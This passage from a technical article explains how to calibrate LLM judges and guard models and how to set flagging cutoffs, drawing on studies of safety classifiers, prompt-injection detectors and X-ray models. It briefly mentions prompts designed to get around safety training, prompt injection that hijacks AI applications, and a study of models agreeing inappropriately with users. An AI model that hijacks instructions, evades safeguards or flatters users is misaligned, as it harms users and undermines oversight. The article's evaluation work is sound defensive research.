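| Which response did people prefer? Qwen 32B | 19.4% | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| RewardBench, Llama 70B | 4.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| RewardBench, Qwen 32B | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Neither stated confidence nor voting was consistently better than the other. The probe did best on most of the difficult comparisons, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals. It lost its advantage on RewardBench, which is easier. Radharapu and colleagues point out that a judge that always reports high confidence looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right, so a low ECE on easy outputs is weak evidence of good calibration on hard ones.

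### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too extreme or too close to 0.5. It divides the logits by a positive number *T*, so the score becomes the logistic function of *d* / *T*, where *d* is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. A *T* above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1.

| Output | Difference in logits | Score | Score with *T* = 2 |
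|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The scores change, but A still ranks above B and B above C. Dividing by a positive number never reverses the order of two differences, and the logistic function always rises. The AUC therefore stays the same, and so does every available pair of true-positive and false-positive rates. A cutoff of 0.82 before scaling does exactly what a cutoff of 0.68 does afterwards. (This assumes a single *T* for all outputs. Different values for different categories could change the order when the categories are pooled.)

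Developers usually choose the *T* that minimises the log loss on a labelled set. The log loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the judge gave to the true answer, so confident mistakes increase it the most. Plaud and colleagues showed that one-bit answers are enough to choose *T*. With one query for each of 1,024 calibration questions, they recovered more than 98% of the improvement that full access to the probabilities gave. Reconstructing the logits through repeated queries took five or six queries per question to do about as well.

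Temperature scaling can't correct a judge's bias towards one answer, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and never moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. MedGemma scored every normal X-ray below 0.5, so it would have answered "no" to all of them at any temperature. Correcting the bias requires changing the cutoff or adding a constant to the difference in logits.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

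Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, audited nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. They measured each model's confidence from its token scores for "safe" and "unsafe" or equivalent labels. For classifying responses, MD-Judge had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) at 11.4%, the original Llama Guard averaged 22.7%, and the highest average was 28.0%. For classifying users' prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average, 14.4%. Several models, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

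A guard model could classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Across the guard models, the average ECE on this dataset was 54.0% for prompts and 20.3% for responses.

A guard model's calibration also depended on which target model had written the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. Each group contained only 33 to 69 responses, spread over 15 bins, so the exact figures are unreliable. In another test, all nine guard models had an ECE of 0.0% on responses from GPT-4, which had clearly refused the harmful requests.

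Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores. They first fitted the temperature on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and applied it everywhere. This reduced Llama Guard's average ECE on responses from 22.7% to 19.4%, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Fitting it on 100 examples from the dataset of interest worked better:

| Guard model | ECE on WildGuardMix responses | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 WildGuardMix examples |
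|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

A hundred relevant labels therefore did more than 450 from elsewhere, although the remaining errors were still large.

They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labeled examples. It divides each label's probability by the probability the judge gives that label for a blank text. Unlike temperature scaling, this shifts the difference in logits by a constant, so it can change verdicts. It improved calibration for most guard models on prompts but often worsened it on responses, where MD-Judge's average ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. One likely reason is that a blank response is safe, so a high probability of "safe" is partly correct and not just bias.

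### What reasoning does to the score

Pan and colleagues found with RubricEval that asking a model for reasons before its verdict makes the verdict more accurate. Chegini and colleagues tested how this affects the score by comparing the same models when they answered directly and when they reasoned first. In both modes, they took the token score at the point where the label belongs.

The judges had two tasks. One was to decide whether a prompt or a response was unsafe, using nine sets of test data. The other was to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that the supplied documents don't support, using six. "Positive" means unsafe or unsupported. The models were:

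- Five general models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.
- Three models that reason by default: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. An empty reasoning section made them answer directly.
- Three fine-tuned judges: a Llama 3 8B model that Chegini and colleagues trained for safety on examples with written reasoning, and two versions of Lynx, a hallucination detector.

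The table below shows accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5, and recall at the cutoff where the false-positive rate is at most 1%. A filter that reads millions of harmless messages may need a rate that low. Each cell gives the result for direct answers, then for answers after reasoning.

| Judge and task | Accuracy | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, safety | 76.9% → 80.6% | 0.884 → 0.855 | 40.0% → 13.8% |
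| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4% → 80.6% | 0.872 → 0.858 | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 71.9% → 83.0% | 0.843 → 0.876 | 46.5% → 35.4% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 81.4% → 85.8% | 0.889 → 0.921 | 51.8% → 39.2% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task. It lowered recall at the 1% false-positive rate in all 19, though in a few by only about a point. On hallucinations, recall at that rate could fall even when the AUC rose, because the AUC averages recall over all false-positive rates, whereas recall at 1% depends on the few negative cases with the highest scores.

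With reasoning, the fine-tuned safety judge caught 76.9% of unsafe texts at a cutoff of 0.5, but it also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% requires a cutoff high enough to remove about 14 of every 15 false alarms. Such a cutoff also removed most of the correct detections, because after reasoning most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, and many mistakes were as extreme as the correct verdicts.

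Reasoning does harm when it gives some safe texts higher scores than many unsafe ones. Extreme scores alone do no harm, since temperature scaling could spread them out again without changing their order.

To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the score. One safe prompt asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The score started at 9% unsafe and rose to 99% as the model wrote about people who might be vulnerable to scams. The average score over many false alarms rose in the same way. That average is weak evidence alone, because an output only counts as a false alarm if its score ends up high. The comparison between the two modes doesn't have this problem.

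In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained three small Qwen3 models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Models trained to give the label directly had an ECE of 3.5% to 5.3% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Models trained through reinforcement learning to reason first were more accurate, but their ECE was 10.7% to 12.2%, and most of their confidence values were close to 100%. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the final token merely copies a decision already present in the reasoning. Its probability then shows how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right.

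Reasoning didn't always reduce recall. On the hallucination dataset CovidQA, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false alarm rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. Reasoning had removed nearly all the false alarms there, leaving a rate of 2.4% even at a cutoff of 0.5. For QwQ-32B on hallucinations, the two modes also had almost the same recall when the operator could accept a 3% false alarm rate, and reasoning was ahead at 5%. For the fine-tuned safety judge, direct answers were still ahead at 5%, by 62.6% to 46.0%.

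Some of the results are based on very few cases. The AegisSafety dataset has only 126 safe prompts, so a 1% false alarm rate allows just one false alarm. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones could behave differently. Still, a fall in all 19 combinations is good reason to test both modes before deploying a strict filter.

Chegini and colleagues tried to regain the lost recall by changing the prompt. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall after reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat. Asking Llama 3 8B for arguments on both sides helped less, raising recall from 15.9% to about 21% on AegisSafety, where direct answers reached 44.0%.

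A simple average of the two modes' scores worked better. On hallucinations, it gave QwQ-32B an accuracy of 86.0% and a recall of 58.0% at the 1% rate, both higher than with either mode alone. Averaging probably helps because the direct score separates outputs to which reasoning gives the same extreme score. On the safety task, the average had the best recall for three of the five general models and slightly lower recall than direct answers for the other two. It takes little more compute than reasoning alone, since the direct answer adds only one token of output.

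### Why a calibrated score can rank badly

Chegini and colleagues also compared token scores with stated confidence. On the safety task, with a prompt that asked for both a label and a confidence, QwQ-32B had the following recall at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Mode | Token score | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| Reasoning first | 16.8% | 15.5% |

On several datasets, recall with stated confidence was zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities. Both findings can be true because calibration and ranking are different properties.

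In the extreme case, a judge could give every output a score equal to the base rate. If 10% of outputs are unsafe and every output scores 0.10, the judge is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate unsafe outputs from safe ones.

A judge that states only a few different values can have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and the judge uses only two scores:

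| Score | Outputs | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 900 | 45 | 855 |

This judge is also perfectly calibrated, since 55% of the first group and 5% of the second are unsafe. Flagging the first group catches 55% of the unsafe outputs, with a false-positive rate of 45/900, or 5%. If the operator can accept a false-positive rate of only 1%, the cutoff has to be above 0.55, and the filter catches nothing. Token scores can take many more values, so the operator can usually find a cutoff that stays within the limit and still catches some unsafe outputs. QwQ-32B's two kinds of score ranked outputs similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for direct answers, which suggests that coarseness explains much of the difference at strict cutoffs.

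A judge can rank outputs perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example by scoring every unsafe output 0.51 and every safe one 0.49. A filter that must keep false alarms below a fixed rate needs good ranking near the top of the scale. Calibration matters when someone uses the score as a probability, for instance to estimate how many flagged outputs are unsafe.

Studies disagree even about which score is better calibrated. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions. In African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 56.1% for stated confidence and 42.9% for token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. Stated confidence was worse at ranking answers in both African languages and English.

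Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the disagreement arises partly because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. They took five open models' answers to questions from four datasets and kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed. They then measured the answer's token probability after the bare question and after the full prompt that had produced the answer.

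| Score | Average ECE | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 43.3% | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 30.9% | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 30.8% | 0.757 |

Whether stated confidence or token probability ranked answers better depended on the context. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, switching between the bare question and the original prompt clearly reversed which score had the higher AUC, with correct answers as the positive class. The average ECE barely changed, but only because the token probabilities were too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt.

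These answers to factual questions were often several tokens long, so the effect on a one-word verdict may be smaller. A developer can avoid the problem by taking the token score from the same prompt that produces the verdict. If that prompt changes, the old scores and any cutoff based on them may no longer apply.

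## How is the cutoff chosen?

Acting on a judge's printed answer amounts to using a cutoff of 0.5. This minimises the number of errors if the scores are calibrated for the outputs being judged, so it is the right choice only when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that standard learning methods build in this assumption because they are designed to maximise accuracy.

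Both conditions often fail. Wienholt and colleagues looked for the best cutoff for each of 13 findings in chest X-rays, counting errors on yes and no cases equally. The best cutoff was below 0.5 for 11 of them. For the same model, it was 0.072 for fluid around the lungs and 0.899 for support devices.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is the use of hidden instructions to hijack an AI application. These detectors read inputs rather than outputs. At the default cutoff of 0.5, the decision model Jev missed 65% of attacks and flagged 5% of harmless texts, while GPT-5.5 missed 17% and flagged 13%. Two small classifiers from Meta each missed more than 90% of attacks. An operator who kept the default would have got a very different balance of errors depending on the detector, without having chosen that balance.

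### The available choices

To see which trade-offs a judge allows, a developer scores a labelled set of outputs and gradually lowers the cutoff from the highest score. Each output flagged along the way is either a true positive or a false positive. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every step gives the ROC curve, which runs from (0, 0), where nothing is flagged, to (1, 1), where everything is. The developer can reach any point on this curve by changing the cutoff, but needs a better judge or a better prompt to get a higher true-positive rate at the same false-positive rate.

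The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for the same cutoffs. It depends on the base rate π as well as on the judge:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

If harmful outputs become rarer but the outputs are otherwise similar, the ROC curve stays the same while the precision-recall curve falls. The area under the precision-recall curve is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. In Lan and colleagues' data, 88% of the texts were attacks, so a detector that scored texts at random would have had an area of about 0.88. The smaller of Meta's classifiers had an area of 0.91 but caught only 0.9% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

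Suppose a judge reads a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the operator is considering two points on its curve.

| | Lenient cutoff | Strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 80% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hits | 800 | 400 |
| Misses | 200 | 600 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 7% | 29% |

Going from the strict cutoff to the lenient one catches 400 more harmful outputs and adds 8,991 false alarms, or about 22 for each additional harmful output caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful output than to raise a false alarm. The next table gives the total harm from both kinds of error, with one false alarm as the unit.

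| Cost of a miss | No filter | Strict cutoff | Lenient cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,599 | 10,190 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 6,999 | 11,990 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 30,999 | 19,990 |

The lenient cutoff is better than the strict one only if a miss is more than about 22.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, using no filter is better than using either cutoff. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the strict filter is better than none, but the lenient one is still worse than none.

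### Least expected cost

The same reasoning gives a cutoff for individual outputs. Let *p* be the probability that an output is a true yes case, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the output has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the output is harmless. Passing it has an expected cost of *p* · C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

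*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff is 1/2. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the operator should flag even outputs that are 98% likely to be harmless. The cutoff depends only on this ratio. If correct decisions also carry some loss, C_FP becomes the extra loss from flagging a harmless output instead of passing it, and C_FN the extra loss from passing a harmful one instead of flagging it.

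The costs can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the transaction, it loses the whole amount if the transaction is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. The bank should then refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud is at least 15%, and a $1,000 transaction if it is at least 4%. A filter for a medical chatbot could likewise use a lower cutoff for doses of dangerous drugs than for doses of vitamins.

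This rule makes the operator's priorities explicit, but few operators can put a number on the damage a harmful reply does them. The formula also requires calibrated probabilities, as Roitman (2026) stresses in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, and calibration is difficult to check for low probabilities. If a developer labels 100 outputs that each have a true 2% chance of being harmful, there is a 13% chance that none of them are harmful.

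An alternative to the formula is to try every possible cutoff on a labelled set and choose the one with the lowest total error, weighting each error by how serious it is. This works for uncalibrated scores too, because it uses only their order. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, apply both methods to a credit-scoring task in which one type of error counts three times as much as the other. The formula gives a cutoff of 3/4, but the cutoff with the lowest weighted error in the data was substantially different. The slides recommend choosing the cutoff on data that the model wasn't trained on and, if two cutoffs tie, taking the one whose neighbours also have low weighted error.

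Costs can also guide the choice of judge. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and calculated the expected cost per item as

(1 − π) · FPR + π · λ · (miss rate)

where λ is the cost of a miss in false alarms. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% of harmless items and missed 8.7% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 9.8% of harmless items but missed 54.1% of harmful ones. When 5% of content is harmful and both errors cost the same, Qwen's expected cost is 0.18 and OLMo's is 0.12. Hu therefore prefers OLMo when harmful content is rare. By the same formula, however, flagging nothing would cost 0.05. With a miss costing 10 false alarms, Qwen's cost is 0.22, OLMo's is 0.36 and that of flagging nothing is 0.50, so a filter finally pays for itself.

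Hu concludes that the choice of model determines the balance between misses and false alarms, but this is true only if every model keeps its default cutoff. With a higher cutoff, Qwen would flag fewer harmless items. A fair comparison would set each model's cutoff according to how serious misses and false alarms are assumed to be.

### Adjusting for the base rate

A score calibrated on one base rate is wrong for another. Developers often test judges on balanced sets, with as many yes cases as no cases, whereas harmful outputs may be one in a hundred or one in a thousand in use. Elkan gives the correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). If the scores are calibrated for a base rate of *b* and the actual base rate is *b*′, then

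new odds = old odds × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and *b* / (1 − *b*) is 1 on a balanced set. If only 1% of outputs are actually harmful, the new odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1/11, so the probability that the output is harmful is about 0.08 rather than 0.9.

We can work backwards to find the cutoff for the uncorrected score. For the last column below, we assume that a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, so the operator wants to flag everything with a true probability of at least 1/51.

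| Actual base rate | True probability behind a balanced score of 0.9 | Cutoff on the balanced score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.95 |

The cutoff should be lower when misses do more harm and higher when yes cases are rarer. An operator who applied the formula's 0.02 cutoff to scores calibrated on balanced data would flag far too many outputs. If the judge provides token scores, the operator can correct for this by adding a constant to the yes logit minus the no logit. Here, with 1% of cases being yes, the constant is log(1/99), or about −4.6.

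The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless outputs have changed, and that each kind still looks like its counterpart in the labelled set. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. Jev's average score was 0.98 for prompts from AdvBench, whose harmful requests are blatant, and 0.87 for the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with similar-looking safe ones. If users switched from the first kind of harmful request to the second, the meaning of each score would change even if the base rate stayed the same.

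### A cap on false alarms, or a floor on precision

Many operators can't say how much harm a miss does but know how many false alarms they can tolerate. They can cap the false-positive rate and choose the lowest cutoff that stays within the cap, which gives the highest recall the cap allows. Setting this cutoff requires only examples whose correct answer is no. With 1,000 labelled harmless outputs and a cap of 1%, the operator sorts their scores and puts the cutoff just above the eleventh highest, so that at most ten are flagged. The operator still needs labelled harmful outputs to find out what the filter catches.

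A classifier held to a cap on false positives may catch very few attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, Jev caught 12.5% of the attacks in Lan and colleagues' data and GPT-5.5 caught 8.4%, although GPT-5.5 had the higher AUC (0.897 versus 0.871). A cap also doesn't determine what share of flagged outputs are harmful. The lenient cutoff in the million-output example meets a 1% cap, but 93% of the outputs it flags are harmless.

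Cognetti and Krishnamachari used Jev to screen prompts before they reached a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They chose cutoffs under two caps on the share of 250 safe prompts that went unanswered, either because Jev blocked them or because the model refused.

| Cap on unanswered safe prompts | Cutoff | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.765 | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0.51 | 2.4% |

These figures come from the same prompts used to choose the cutoffs. When a cutoff was chosen on 60% of the data with a cap of 10% and tested on the rest, 14% of the safe prompts went unanswered. The test included only about 100 safe prompts, so chance could explain much of the gap. Still, a cutoff that just meets the cap on a small labelled set could exceed it on new prompts. To reduce this risk, the developer can leave a margin or use a statistical method that guarantees, with a stated probability, that the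 cap will be met.

A precision floor suits a different problem, where someone has to act on every flag. The operator picks the highest recall at which, say, at least 20% of flags are correct. In the million-output example the strict cutoff qualifies, with 29%, and the lenient one doesn't. Rearranging the formula for precision turns a floor of *m* into a limit on the false-positive rate:

FPR ≤ TPR × π / (1 − π) × (1 − *m*) / *m*

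If 0.1% of outputs are harmful and the classifier catches 40% of them, precision of at least 50% requires a false-positive rate of no more than 0.04%. Few labelled datasets contain enough harmless outputs to measure a rate that small.

Whether a cutoff meets the precision floor also depends on the base rate. If the number of harmful outputs in the example fell from 1,000 to 500, the precision of the strict cutoff would drop from 29% to 17%, below the 20% floor, even though the judge had not changed. The operator would have to raise the cutoff and catch a smaller share of the harmful outputs. However, raising the cutoff does not always increase precision. Near the top of the scale, so few outputs score above the cutoff that a single harmless one with a very high score can lower precision sharply.

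### Highest F1

Researchers often choose the cutoff with the highest F1, because this doesn't require them to estimate how harmful each kind of error is. In the million-output example, F1 is 0.14 at the lenient cutoff and 0.33 at the strict one, so this rule selects the strict one.

Choosing the cutoff that maximizes F1 implicitly weighs wrong flags against missed yes cases. F1 is 2TP divided by the sum of the outputs flagged and the true yes cases. Flagging one more output with probability *p* of being a yes case adds, on average, 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. With calibrated scores, the best cutoff is therefore half of the highest F1 the judge can reach. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) concludes that this cutoff can never exceed 0.5, since F1 can't exceed 1. *Optimal rates for F-score binary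 classification* (2019) extends the result to versions of the score that give recall more weight. For F2, a common version, the limit is 0.2.

Under the cost formula, each cutoff chosen to maximise F1 implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. A judge whose best F1 is 0.9 gets a cutoff of 0.45, which treats a miss as 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. A judge whose best F1 is 0.33 gets a cutoff of about 0.17, which treats a miss as five times as bad. This is a strange way to set the ratio, because the harm from a missed output doesn't depend on how good the judge is. The 2014 paper proves that, in the extreme case, a judge that gives every output the same score maximises F1 by flagging everything.

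The limit of 0.5 applies to calibrated probabilities, and the best cutoff on raw scores can be higher. On a set of 970 prompts, Cognetti and Krishnamachari found the highest F1 for harmful prompts, 0.971, at a cutoff of 0.60. With calibrated scores, the best cutoff would have been near 0.49, so Jev's middling scores were probably somewhat too high for this mix of prompts. On the same prompts, they also measured macro-F1, which gives the safe and harmful classes equal weight, for the final outcome after the target model had answered or refused. Macro-F1 was highest at a cutoff of 0.74.

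### Highest sensitivity plus specificity

Wienholt and colleagues chose their X-ray cutoffs by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is the same as maximising Youden's J. The rule does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient when the base rate is unknown or the labelled set has an artificial mix of positives and negatives. It also suits comparisons between models, as Collot and colleagues argued.

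Maximizing J is usually a poor way to choose a filter's cutoff. J gives all the yes cases together the same weight as all the no cases together. If yes cases are 0.1% of outputs, each one counts as much as 999 no cases, and the best cutoff on a calibrated score is the base rate, 0.001. In the million-output example, J is 0.79 at the lenient cutoff and 0.40 at the strict one, so maximizing J selects the lenient cutoff, while F1 selects the strict one. The lenient cutoff suits an operator for whom a miss is 999 times worse than a false alarm, but most operators would get far more false alarms than they wanted.

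### Two cutoffs with review between them

An operator can also use two cutoffs, passing outputs below the lower one, blocking those at or above the higher one, and sending the rest to a person or a stronger model. If a review costs *r* and always finds the right answer, it is the cheapest option when

*r* / C_FN < *p* < 1 − *r* / C_FP

Lan and colleagues used illustrative costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. With those costs and a perfect reviewer, the operator should pass outputs that score below 0.005, block those above 0.5 and review the rest. Without review, the single cutoff would be 1/101, or about 0.01. The review range shrinks as the review cost rises, and it vanishes when that cost reaches about 0.99.

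In the million-output example, the operator could block everything above the strict cutoff and have people review the outputs that score between the strict and lenient cutoffs. The reviewers would read 9,391 outputs, 400 of them harmful. If they made no mistakes, the system would catch 800 harmful outputs, as the lenient cutoff does, with only the 999 false alarms of the strict one. If a miss has a weight of 50, a false alarm 1, and a review 0.5, the weighted total is about 15,700, compared with 19,990 for the better single cutoff. If a review has the same weight as a false alarm, the total rises to 20,390, which is worse than the single cutoff.

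Real reviewers make mistakes, and a band is no better than the reviewer behind it, as a test by Lan and colleagues shows. They sent uncertain cases to GPT-5.5, with its cutoff set at 0.0527 to avoid misses. On the data used to choose that cutoff, GPT-5.5 missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of harmless texts. To get misses down to 1%, each of the three detectors had to send GPT-5.5 more than 91% of all inputs, and the combined system still blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless ones. By the paper's own cost figures, this came to between 1.35 and 1.39 per input, compared with 0.12 for blocking every input unread, since only 12% of the inputs were harmless. These figures can't guide a deployment, because the test mix was so unlike ordinary traffic.

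Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared one cutoff with two. In the two-cutoff version, prompts scoring from 0.30 up to 0.90 went to the target model, and Jev then checked its response.

| Setting | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts unanswered | Responses reviewed, as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | – |
| One cutoff, 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% | – |
| Two cutoffs, 0.30 and 0.90 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
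| One cutoff, 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | – |
| Two cutoffs, 0.60 and 0.80 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Raising the single cutoff to 0.765 rescued as many safe prompts as the band did and let fewer harmful prompts through. After tuning, the band was ahead by about five prompts out of 720, and on held-out prompts it had no advantage. The reviewer was weak here too, since a human check found that six of the 13 responses it blocked were safe.

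The band worked better in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), where the reviewer was a much stronger judge, GPT-6. Jev's verdict stood if the probability of its chosen label was at least some cutoff, such as 0.9. For a yes/no question, that cutoff means GPT-6 reviews scores between 0.1 and 0.9. On 3,000 answers that had to agree with supplied evidence, a cutoff of 0.9 sent 17% to GPT-6 and kept 99.8% of GPT-6's accuracy at 20% of its price. On difficult comparisons in mathematics, coding and logic, 65% had to go to GPT-6.

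Li and colleagues choose the cutoff by running both judges on about 100 labelled items from the task. They take the cutoff that sends the fewest items to GPT-6 while losing no more than two points of accuracy. A more cautious version requires a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. This reduced the risk of a larger loss from about 45% to about 5%. On one set of labelled pairs, a cutoff of 0.9 lost exactly two points, but the pessimistic estimate was 4.3, so the cautious rule moved the cutoff to 0.95. The method counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. An operator who considers one of these errors worse than the other needs a lopsided band, like the one from 0.005 to 0.5.

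If the number of reviewers is fixed, the operator can instead send them a set share of the outputs, starting with those that have the lowest confidence scores. Hu tested this with half of the items going to review. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate fell from 13.6% on all items to 4.4% on the half that was not reviewed. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from 32% to 25%, because many of its errors had high confidence scores and reviewers would not have seen them.

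### One cutoff per criterion and per judge

A single cutoff for several criteria is right only if their scores mean the same thing and their errors are equally serious. The X-ray cutoffs of 0.072 and 0.899 show how much the scales can differ. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) classified human-written sentences by the values they express, a task in which most labels are rare. On one pair of labels, tuning the cutoffs raised macro-F1 from 0.41 to 0.57 without changing the model.

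Two forms of the same question can need different cutoffs. Li and colleagues asked Jev to choose between two labels and, separately, to say whether one of them was correct. The probabilities it gave for the same answer differed by 0.055 on average, which is enough to move an output across a strict cutoff.

Classifiers with different cutoffs need a common scale before their scores are averaged. Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, trained nine small classifiers of malicious prompts on different datasets and gave each one the cutoff with the highest F1 on its own data. They then shifted each classifier's scores so that its cutoff became 0.5, averaged the shifted scores of several classifiers, and flagged prompts with an average above 0.5. For example, if one classifier has a cutoff of 0.2 and scores a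 prompt 0.3, and another has a cutoff of 0.8 and scores it 0.75, the shifted scores are 0.6 and 0.45. Their average is 0.525, so the prompt counts as malicious.

The shift gives the classifiers the same cutoff, but their scores still span different ranges around it. The first classifier's shifted scores can run from 0.3 to 1.3 and the second's from −0.3 to 0.7, so a confident "malicious" from the first can outweigh a confident "safe" from the second. Shifting the logits instead would avoid these uneven ranges. On prompts from new sources, the version with randomly chosen classifiers missed 34% of malicious prompts and flagged 31% of safe ones, even though its cutoffs had the highest F1 on familiar data.

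Every extra cutoff also needs its own labelled yes cases, and rare criteria may not have any. Wienholt and colleagues had 234 X-ray images for choosing cutoffs on one dataset. None showed a fracture, so they could not set a cutoff for fractures.

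## How is a cutoff tested, and against whose labels?

Every rule for choosing a cutoff compares the judge's scores with labels, so mistakes in the labels affect the cutoff. The labels usually come from people. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for grant applicants, Anthropic asks researchers to check model graders against expert labels and report the agreement. The guide lists the lack of any such check as a common fault.

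### Agreement beyond chance

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models that agree with users when they shouldn't, checks its judge's verdicts against human labels, where "yes" means that the response agreed inappropriately. Three people labelled 299 responses without seeing the verdicts. The study treated the majority label as the true answer.

| | People: yes | People: no | Total |
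|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: yes** | 131 | 24 | 155 |
| **Judge: no** | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| **Total** | 131 | 168 | 299 |

The judge matched the people on 275 of 299 responses, or 92.0%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The judge answered "yes" 51.8% of the time and the people 43.8%. If both had kept those proportions but assigned their labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.518 × 0.438 + 0.482 × 0.562 of the responses, or 49.8%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the judge achieved:

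κ = (0.920 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) = 0.84

The kappa is high, but all 24 errors are false alarms. The judge's false-positive rate is 14%, and it would label 52% of responses as inappropriate agreement, compared with 44% for the people. Kappa doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses, so a report should also give the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

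Raw agreement is most misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose people label 20 of 1,000 outputs harmful and the judge flags ten, five of them correctly. The two agree on 98% of outputs, although the judge misses three-quarters of the harmful ones. They would agree on about 97% by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.32.

Kappa depends on the base rate too. A judge with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% has a kappa of 0.80 when half the outputs are yes cases, 0.59 when 10% are, and 0.14 when 1% are. Kappas from datasets with different base rates are therefore not comparable, and neither are the verbal grades many papers attach to them, such as "substantial" for values above 0.6.

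### How well would another person do?

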